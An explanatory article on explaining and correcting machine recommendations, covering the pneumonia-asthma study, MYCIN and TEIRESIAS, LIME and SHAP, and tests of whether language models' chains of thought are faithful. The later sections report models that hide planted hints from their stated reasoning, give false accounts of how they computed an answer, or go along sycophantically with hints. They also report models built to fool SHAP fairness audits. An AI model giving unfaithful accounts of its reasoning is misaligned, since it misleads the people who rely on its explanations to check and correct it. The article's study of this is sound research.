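# Dialogue between people and machines to explain and correct machine recommendations

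## What it means to explain and correct a machine's recommendation

Machine-learning models recommend medical treatments, loan decisions and answers to questions, and many give no reasons that a person can check. Since the 1970s, researchers have looked for ways to get such reasons from a program and to correct the program when the reasons are bad. Much of this work uses dialogue, in which the program gives its output, a person responds, and the response changes what happens next.

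*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a study that compared several machine-learning methods at predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. With good predictions, hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for them. Neural networks predicted best. On one set of records, they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived; guessing scores 0.5. The researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

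Their reason came from another method in the comparison, a program that learned if-then rules from the records. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals had treated asthmatics with pneumonia as urgent cases and had often sent them straight to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to seek care sooner, as Caruana (2017) notes in lecture slides. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general, so a model that sent asthmatics home because of their low death rate would deny them the care that had lowered it.

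The researchers inferred, without seeing it directly, that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, because the networks had been trained on the same kind of records. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatics, but they worried about other patterns the networks might have learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too.

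The worry looks justified in hindsight. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 patients from the original study, trained a readable model on 9,847 of them and tested it on the rest. They found the asthma pattern again and two others that the first team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk. They suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. According to a later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network probably also contained the chest-pain error, but no one knew because the rule-learning program had happened not to produce a rule about chest pain.

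### What a learned model is

A learned model turns inputs into an output by arithmetic. The inputs in the pneumonia study were 46 facts about each patient, among them age, breathing rate, blood tests and asthma. The output was a probability of death. Between them stand the weights, numbers that fix how much each input counts. In logistic regression the whole calculation fits on two lines. The model multiplies each input x by its weight w, adds the products to a constant b, and converts the total s into a probability p:

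s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

About one patient in ten died, which corresponds to a total of roughly −2.2. If the weight on asthma were −0.5 (an invented figure), asthma would move an otherwise average patient's total to −2.7 and lower the forecast from 10% to about 6%. Changing the weight to +0.5 would raise the forecast to about 15%.

A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these weights, adjusting them until the outputs fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The designers choose the records, the form of the arithmetic and the procedure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it this way: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". This does little harm with logistic regression, because asthma has one weight and a doctor can look it up.

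A neural network does the arithmetic in layers. The first layer computes many weighted sums of the inputs, passes each sum through a curved function, and sends the results to the next layer. Asthma now acts through many weights at once, and its effect can depend on the patient's age, blood pressure and every other input. The designers can print every weight and still not know how asthma changes the forecast. This problem is much greater in current language models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts them with ordinary software, in which a feature exists because a programmer put it there. He describes the inside of a language model as "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

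### Reasons that are true and reasons that convince

A *recommendation* here is the output of a learned model that a person may act on, such as "low risk, treat at home". A *rationale* is the stated reasons for one recommendation, in terms a person can follow, for example "low risk, because this patient is 45, has a normal temperature and has a history of asthma".

A rationale is *faithful* if it reports what actually determined the model's output, and *plausible* if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticizes researchers for conflating the two. The rationale that cites asthma is faithful, because asthma did lower the predicted risk. It is also implausible to a doctor, which makes it useful, because the doctor questions it and discovers the mistake. If the rationale left out asthma and cited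 only the patient's age and temperature, the doctor would accept it and send the patient home. The paper makes the same point about a judge who reads the reasons behind a forecast of reoffending, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful rationale may be the worst case.

A rationale can be faithful to the model and still be false about the patient. For example, it may be correct that asthma lowered a patient's risk score in the model, even though asthma does not protect people with pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues warn that when a model is easy to read, people are tempted to treat a description of the model as a fact about patients.

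When a model has no readable parts, its users usually rely on a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate procedure produces after the model has given its output. For the pneumonia networks, one could train a second program on doctors' written justifications to write a sentence explaining each forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such a generator is designed to produce plausible explanations, with no guarantee that they are faithful. Doctors do not write that a patient is safe because of asthma, so the generator would hardly ever produce the one sentence that could have exposed the networks' error.

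Readers cannot tell whether a rationale is faithful to the model just by inspecting it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the rationale. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by erasing the inputs that a rationale names and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

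Evidence that people decide better with an explanation is worth having, but it shows only that the explanation is useful, and a useful explanation can be false. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon decide better with the highlights than without them, even though every highlight would be a false account of how the model worked.

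### Override and repair

An *override* rejects one recommendation without changing the model. If a doctor sees an asthmatic patient rated "low risk" and admits the patient anyway, the model will still give the next asthmatic the same low score. A *repair* uses a person's correction to change the model in a way that alters its later recommendations. The logistic regression in the study had also learned the asthma pattern, and changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or a positive number would have repaired it.

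The doctor needs only a judgment about this patient to override the score, and doesn't have to know why it was low or even whether asthma contributed. But to repair the model, someone has to know which part of it caused the error, which other patients the error affects, and what should replace that part.

An override records that a doctor disagreed with a recommendation but gives little information about why. If a doctor admits a pneumonia patient whom the model rated "low risk", the reason could be the patient's asthma, a worrying X-ray, or the lack of anyone at home to help. An asthmatic patient whom the doctor admits receives intensive care, survives, and enters the records as another asthmatic who did well. If the hospital later retrains the model on those records, the doctor's good overrides will strengthen the model's mistaken association between asthma and low risk.

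A person who has found the cause must still choose among repairs that treat later patients differently. Setting the weight for asthma to zero makes the model ignore it, which is an improvement but still understates the danger. A positive weight requires someone to choose its value. Another option for the networks was to relabel the asthmatics in the training data as deaths, but Caruana and colleagues observe that this confuses receiving care with dying. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) suggest adding an input that records whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, so that training could separate the effect of the care from the effect of the disease.

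Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) remarks in another set of slides that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer. That makes sense, because an insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they usually get. Using the same predictions to decide who gets that care is dangerous.

### MYCIN and TEIRESIAS

One early program let an expert who objected to a recommendation fix what had caused it. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, which asked a doctor about a patient with an infection and recommended antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules, each with a number for its strength. Under one rule, if a gram-negative, rod-shaped organism can live with or without oxygen and the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae.

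*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how a doctor could question the program. When MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The screen then showed the rule above in English, with the conditions already established listed separately from the one still open. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal that the rule served. Typing HOW showed what had established a given condition, which might be another rule or the doctor's earlier answer. These commands grew out of a debugging aid that printed the current rule in program code, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the team's later book about the project.

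Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, extended the commands into TEIRESIAS, a program for correcting MYCIN. The paper prints a complete session, in which MYCIN has listed *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely causes of an infection. The expert rejects *Pseudomonas* and names two other bacteria that should have appeared. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that led to *Pseudomonas*, which applies only if the organism's family is unknown. The expert accepts the rule but replies that the family should have been known to be Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displays two rules that might have established the family and marks the condition that made each one fail. The expert finds nothing wrong with either rule, so a rule must be missing.

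The expert types a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS translates it into code, then back into English for the expert to approve. The translation is wrong, so the expert corrects it. TEIRESIAS then proposes an extra condition, because similar rules usually have one, and reruns the case. The single new rule removes *Pseudomonas* from the results and adds both missing bacteria.

This was a demonstration under favorable conditions. Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a working rule, and the log lists "Dr. Davis" as the author of the replacement. The team considered the experiment a success, but the infectious-disease specialists on the project never used the full program routinely, according to *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the book. The closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, reports that MYCIN itself never reached the hospital wards and that the team retired its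 infectious-disease rules in 1978.

Still, the session shows what a repair through dialogue requires. People in the users' own profession had defined the rules, so a doctor could judge them. The rules used only 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program answered WHY by translating the rule it was actually running. This guaranteed that the explanation was faithful. When the expert changed the rule, the program's behaviour changed with it. Davis acknowledged that the approach assumes the expert can think in the program's terms.

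Even MYCIN could display its rules but not justify them. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* traces this gap to the lack of any stored reasons for the rules. Had the asthma rule been in MYCIN, WHY would have printed the rule without the explanation about intensive care, which the doctor would have had to supply.

This arrangement can survive when a program learns from data. The program that produced the asthma rule learned it from records and still expressed it in words a doctor uses. The arrangement broke down with models such as neural networks, whose internal parts don't correspond to terms doctors use. No physician defined the intermediate sums in a network, no template translates them into English, and a doctor who objects to a forecast has no rule to strike out.

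### Four proposals and three questions

Four proposals aim to restore a useful exchange between a person and a model of this kind. The first lets people ask the model questions and follow-up questions until they understand the recommendation well enough to judge it. The second shows people the model's reasons and changes the model when they correct those reasons. In the third, the person and the model trade predictions without giving reasons, and each revises in response to the other until they agree. The fourth presents the best case for each option and leaves the decision to the person.

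Each proposal needs somewhat different evidence. Questioning the model and hearing the case for each option can both leave the model unchanged, so their value depends on whether people catch more of its mistakes. Correcting the model's reasons is meant to improve the model, so the test is whether it does. Trading predictions makes sense if the person and the model each have information the other lacks, so the question is whether the two together do better than the model alone. That question also applies to the other proposals, because a doctor who does better with a model's help may still do worse than the model alone.

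## Why a prediction is hard to turn into reasons

A neural network's forecasts about patients are hard to explain for three reasons. The computation is too large to write out. Most of the quantities inside it don't match any concept that doctors use. And doctors usually want to know why the model gave one forecast rather than another, but a list of weights doesn't explain that. These difficulties arise even in models that predict from *features*, which are recorded inputs such as age or blood pressure. Language models, which can also write out reasons of their own, add further problems.

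### A computation too large to state

Suppose a network takes 46 facts about each pneumonia patient and passes them through two layers of 100 sums each to produce one forecast. This network is tiny by current standards, yet it contains 14,901 weights and constants. A printout of them all would describe the calculation faithfully, but no doctor could use it.

A model can be too large to understand even when each of its parts is readable. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that scores the risk in reports of possible child abuse from 1 to 20, to help social workers decide which ones to investigate. It is a linear regression, so each feature has a single weight, but it uses more than 400 features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that when hundreds of features contribute to a prediction, it is unreasonable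 to expect anyone to understand the reason for it, even if they can look up every weight.

### Quantities without names

A doctor can summarize fever, fast breathing and low blood pressure as signs of sepsis. The intermediate sums in a network mostly don't correspond to concepts like that. If they did, an explanation could name a few of them and leave out the arithmetic. According to *Glyph* (2026), a single number inside a large clinical model typically mixes several unrelated medical concepts, so nobody can read it directly.

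Researchers try to separate the mixture with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses the numbers as a much longer list of components, only a few of which are active for any one patient. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) applies this method to a model of health records with 14.5 million weights. Close to the input, 45.7% of the components responded to only one kind of entry in the record. Several layers later, only 0.5% did, and components there responded to about 30 kinds of entry from several areas of medicine. When the researchers compared runs with different random starting points, only 21% of the components reappeared, so a component named in one run may be absent from the next.

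Researchers can interpret some of what happens inside a model. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, examined a model that makes predictions from tables of data and found recognizable quantities inside it, such as regression coefficients and the intermediate results of a formula. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) reports that some units of the same model are selective for high-level concepts, but only moderately.

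People may be able to learn a concept they have no name for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give an example from chess in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that human players did not have, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Concepts that no explanation could get across are a harder case. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls these "alien concepts" and conjectures, without proof, that networks rely on few of them.

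A prediction can be hard to explain because the model's inputs are hard to understand. One feature of the child-welfare model read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Most of the confusion and distrust that Zytek and colleagues observed came from the features, even though people had chosen them and written them in ordinary language. In another of their projects, clinicians found some statistics computed from a patient's vital signs harder to interpret than the original signals.

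Clear names don't guarantee that a reason will make sense to an expert. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for patients with sepsis. Seeing an AI's suggested dose moved the doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour. Adding a list of the features that most influenced the suggestion made no real difference (85 ml). Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was why the list had no effect, but they note that if a model is valuable because it finds patterns that doctors miss, a true account of those patterns may well seem wrong to doctors.

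### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Weld and Bansal give the example of a program that identifies a photograph as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. Someone who asks why it isn't a chickadee should be told about the color, but someone who asks why it isn't a pair of blue jeans should be told about the wings and beak, since both are blue. The photograph, the model and the output are the same in both cases. A list of the model's weights would be the same too, so it can't be a good answer to both questions.

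People sometimes want to know how to change a future outcome. The 19 child-welfare screeners interviewed for *Sibyl* (2021) were interested in what could change about a child to lower the risk score. But their model had learned which features are correlated with risk, not which ones cause it. Advice based on such correlations could be badly wrong. With the pneumonia records, for example, a patient's forecast would improve if the patient had asthma.

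### LIME

The two standard post-hoc methods both produce a short list of features, each with a number. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which finds a simple model that behaves like the real one near a single case but does not describe the whole model.

To explain a forecast of flu, for example, LIME first describes the patient in terms that it can switch on or off, such as "sneeze" and "headache". It creates many variants of the patient by switching some of these off at random, runs the real model on every variant, and gives more weight to variants that resemble the actual patient. It then fits a simple model to the results. In symbols, it chooses the simple model g that minimizes

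L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the real model and π measures how close each variant is to the patient. L is the mismatch between f and g. To compute it, LIME squares the difference between their outputs for each variant, multiplies it by the variant's closeness, and sums the results. Ω penalizes complexity in g. In the usual version, g is a weighted sum, and the penalty rules out any g with more than a fixed number of nonzero weights. The flu explanation might list sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it.

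Such lists can expose mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the outputs of a program that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. Its evidence included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a pattern peculiar to this collection and would have failed on messages from elsewhere.

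The paper that introduced LIME also describes two cases where the method fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image regions can explain that, because the tone covers the whole image. And if the model being explained is strongly nonlinear even among similar cases, no weighted sum will match it. But LIME can measure the mismatch and report it to the user.

### SHAP

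*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes its method, SHAP, from game theory, where *Shapley values* are a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output.

The calculation starts from the average and reveals the patient's features one at a time. After each step it works out the output one would now expect, averaging over the features still hidden, and credits the change to the feature just revealed. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The share of feature i is

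φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The factor with factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The shares add up to the difference between this output and the average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of dividing up the output has this property together with two others: a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. If a model adds up weighted features and those features are independent, each feature's share is its weight multiplied by the patient's difference from the average for that feature. In a logistic regression with a weight of −0.5 on asthma, where one patient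 in ten has asthma, SHAP would show that asthma lowered an asthmatic patient's total by 0.45, and a doctor reading that would spot the problem.

With 46 features there are about 70 trillion sets S to consider. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are intractable in general, so software estimates them. A common shortcut fills in the hidden features as if they were unrelated to the known ones, so it runs the model on patients who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with the medical history of an 80-year-old. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes how other researchers exploited this by building models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the impossible ones, which made the SHAP explanations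 look fair.

### Two drugs that cancel each other

Exact values have problems too, even in a model with two inputs. Suppose drugs A and B each cure a disease alone but cancel each other out when taken together. The model therefore outputs 1, for recovery, if a patient takes exactly one drug, and 0 otherwise. All four combinations are equally likely, so the average output is 0.5.

For a patient on both drugs, revealing drug A first leaves the expected output at 0.5, because half the patients on A also take B, so A gets 0. Revealing B then lowers the output to 0, so B gets −0.5. In the opposite order, B gets 0 and A gets −0.5, so each drug averages −0.25. For a patient on one drug, the output rises from 0.5 to 1 instead, so the drug taken and the absence of the other drug each average +0.25.

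| Patient takes | Output | SHAP value for A | SHAP value for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| A only | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| B only | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Both drugs | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

SHAP does have an advantage here over methods that test features one at a time. Knowing about only one drug doesn't help predict recovery, so those methods would give neither drug any importance. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) uses the same pattern to argue for Shapley values, which give both features equal importance.

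But the list leaves out what a doctor needs to know. Stopping one drug cures the patient and stopping both does not, yet the two negative numbers suggest that both drugs are harming the patient and should be stopped. A patient on neither drug gets the same two numbers but needs to start one.

In a different model, each drug is harmful whether or not the patient takes the other. The output is 1 with neither drug, 0.5 with one and 0 with both. The average is again 0.5, and for a patient on both drugs SHAP again gives −0.25 to each. The doctor should stop both drugs under this model but exactly one under the original, and nobody could tell from the SHAP values which model produced them.

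In the original model, all the effect comes from the combination of the two drugs. SHAP divides the effect of a combination equally among its members, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, and the resulting numbers look just like separate effects. These numbers also depend on which drugs other patients take. If only one patient in ten took each drug, independently of the other, the patient on both would get −0.09 for each drug instead of −0.25, with no change to the model or the patient.

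LIME does no better on this example. If it counts all four combinations equally, the closest weighted sum gives both drugs a weight of zero and predicts 0.5 for everyone. If it counts combinations closer to the patient's own more heavily, both weights become negative, and the sum predicts a good chance of recovery for someone who takes neither drug.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind for features that can take many values, such as a dose or an age. Among models as flexible as neural networks, endless pairs share the same SHAP values for a case but respond in opposite ways when a feature changes. Someone who has only the SHAP values can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss at saying whether a higher dose would raise or lower the output. This is a worst-case result, and for some models, such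 as linear ones, SHAP values are a good guide. But the researchers also found failures on average across eight standard datasets.

A value of zero can mislead as well. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, analyze a model with two yes-or-no inputs. If the first input is yes, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is no, the output is 1.5 or −0.5, depending on the second. When both are yes, the first input alone determines the output, yet SHAP gives it 0 and gives the second input +0.25. The researchers attribute this to SHAP's definition of v(S) and propose one based on which features guarantee the output.

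Many of these troubles come back to the contrast. As Kumar and colleagues observe, SHAP answers the question "why this output rather than the average output?" In the drug example the average is 0.5, an outcome that no patient ever has. The doctor's question is why this patient didn't recover when others did, and a different kind of explanation answers it directly, by finding the most similar case with the outcome the person had in mind. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, give the usual recipe, which searches for a case x′ that makes this sum small:

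λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the outcome the person wanted, d is the distance from the actual case x, and λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching that outcome. For the patient on both drugs, the nearest patients who recover are those who take only A or only B. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend deciding on the exact question and running the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear. Both approaches require the person to know what to ask.

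### Simple or complete

Adding a value for each pair of features could repair the SHAP list. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes such extensions. In the drug example, the list for the patient on both drugs would correctly show 0 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for the two together. But a model with 46 features has 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, and a doctor can't read that many numbers either.

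Weld and Bansal write that people want explanations that are both easy to understand and faithful to the model, but that these aims almost always conflict. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves part of this. It measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, and shows that any significantly simpler explanation must disagree with the model on at least one input. If the explanation agreed on every input, it would itself be a shorter program that reproduces the model.

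The theorem doesn't establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong or whether anyone cares about them. It also leaves room for good short explanations. "Patients recover if they take exactly one of the two drugs" is short, complete and easy to follow, and it succeeds where the list fails because English has the words "exactly one". This is part of Hewitt and colleagues' argument for coining new words for the concepts that machines use. For a large network, though, there may be no sentence that is both short and complete.

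An explanation can be faithful but useless, like the printout of 14,901 numbers. An account of the pneumonia network that leaves out asthma would be unfaithful, but still useful, because a doctor could use it to predict many of the network's forecasts. Readers are unlikely to insist on a fuller account. Weld and Bansal cite psychological research in which people preferred an explanation with one cause to one with several, even when the latter was more probable.

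### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Researchers often score explanation methods on faithfulness and assume that a higher score helps users. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They simulated the AI because they would not have known the true explanation with a real model. Participants saw curves that went up and down at random. The researchers had added a peak or a valley to each curve, and this alone determined whether the AI put the curve in class A or class B. The random bumps were about as large as the added peak or valley, which made it hard to spot by eye.

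A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that had supposedly decided the class. One group saw the heatmap in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right part. Each participant practiced on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback, where random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

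| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who named the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People with the 70% and 55% heatmaps did clearly worse than people with the fully correct ones. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because accuracy was already close to guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data fit both no drop and a drop of almost 15 percentage points. Baer and colleagues suspect that the explanation stops helping below a threshold somewhere above 70%. They had no group without a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

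Individual results varied widely around the averages. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, while many of the others did little better than chance. A correct heatmap showed where the decisive stretch was, but participants still had to work out that a peak there meant one class and a valley the other. Of the 23 good predictors, only 12 named the right rule, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of these 11 may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words, and others may have learned to use the heatmap without knowing how the AI decided.

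Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. Of those shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, whose predictions were barely better than guesses, 40% and 37% still agreed.

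## Why a language model's own account of its reasons may be wrong

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, but the explanation is itself an output of the network and can be wrong about the network's computation. If a hospital used a language model to judge pneumonia patients, a doctor could ask why a patient was safe to go home and get a paragraph about age, temperature and breathing. The doctor would not have to interpret any weights, but the paragraph might not describe how the model reached its judgment.

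A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating. It produces a recommendation this way, and then the reasons for it. No separate step inspects the computation behind the recommendation and reports what happened.

Ordinary training doesn't make up for this. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the usual methods score each output by itself. The model first learns to reproduce example texts, then to write responses that earn a high score. Suppose a model rates asthmatics as low risk and, when a doctor asks why, cites their age. Training might compare the rating with hospital records and the explanation with what a doctor would write. Both could score well, because training doesn't compare them with each other.

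*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, adds 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup.

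Many models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can affect the answer, because the model computes each new word from everything written so far. It often improves answers, but it can still be unfaithful. According to Barez and colleagues, the steps in a faithful chain must matter, the answer must depend on them, and the chain must include every important cause of the answer. They used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, relied on the text as an account of what the model had computed.

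### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a known cause of its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then look for any mention of the hint in the reasoning.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied by kind of hint, averaging 53.9% for hints that played on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what someone else thinks.

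People who see only the final answer are less likely to learn about the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed them. All these percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

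A model's written reasoning can look thorough even when it omits a hint the model relied on. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation that ended in 4. The researchers traced the computation inside the model and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

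A model that mentions the hint may still leave out other causes of its answer that nobody planted. The test also works only on models that follow hints. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), following hints is a weakness that is becoming less common, so the test can detect less in the strongest models.

### Damaging the reasoning

Researchers test whether an answer depends on the written steps by cutting a chain of thought short or inserting a mistake, then having the model continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same, the model evidently didn't need the original text to reach it. Lanham and colleagues tried this on Claude models in 2023 and, according to Young, found that how much the answers depended on the steps varied substantially from task to task.

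An unchanged answer can also mean that the model corrected the mistake without writing the correction down. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different result from the model's.

If the answer does change, the steps mattered, but they may still hide the real cause. Damaging a step in the trigonometry derivation might well have changed the answer, even though the derivation left out the hint that shaped it.

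### Changing the factor that the model called decisive

If a model rejects an option because of a missing fact, supplying that fact should make the option more attractive. Rastogi (2026) tested this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, where the candidates were possible answers to quiz-like questions, mostly about films and people.

In one case, Rastogi asked the model Llama-3.1-8B which film's director died later. It chose one film and rejected another, *The Hole in the Wall*, giving as its reason that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to the profile saying that the director died in 2010, and asked again. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead, the model kept its original choice and gave the same reason as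 before.

Rastogi ran about 380 cases like this with three small models. In 25 of them, the model switched to the rejected option after receiving the missing fact but not after receiving the irrelevant sentence. The reverse happened in 7. In the rest, the two sentences had the same effect. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the stated reasons seem to have some influence on the model's choices.

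The evidence is weaker than this result suggests. With three other models the split was 10 to 6, which could easily be chance. With the original models and six options instead of four, it was 32 to 15, which was not significant after Rastogi corrected for the number of comparisons. The clearest result came from the six-option run and was unrelated to the stated reason. The same irrelevant sentence made the model switch to an option more often when Rastogi put it in the profile of the rejected option than in the profile of one the model hadn't mentioned, by 36 cases to 9. The rejected option is usually the runner-up, so almost any change might make the model choose it.

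About 32% of the specific complaints the model gave as reasons were false, because the fact it called missing was in the profile.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, criticize the practice of testing explanations by editing the input. Removing a comma can change a language model's output, and the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, so a single changed output proves little. One remedy is to run each version many times. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses before each edit and 30 after. The model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". This is good evidence that the names had misled the model, and it didn't require the model to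 explain anything.

### Why the explanations still help

Mayne and colleagues asked whether a model's explanations help an observer predict its behavior. They took descriptions of patients, employees and others from seven public datasets and had 18 models make a yes-or-no judgment about each, such as whether a man in his forties with chest pain has heart disease. Each model also explained its judgment. A second language model then guessed how the first would judge another case that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

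If the predictor is right a fraction a₀ of the time without explanations and a₁ with them, the gain is

G = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

For example, raising accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 30%, because the explanations have removed 0.06/0.20 of the errors. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. The predictors were five language models, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations would help people.

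Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

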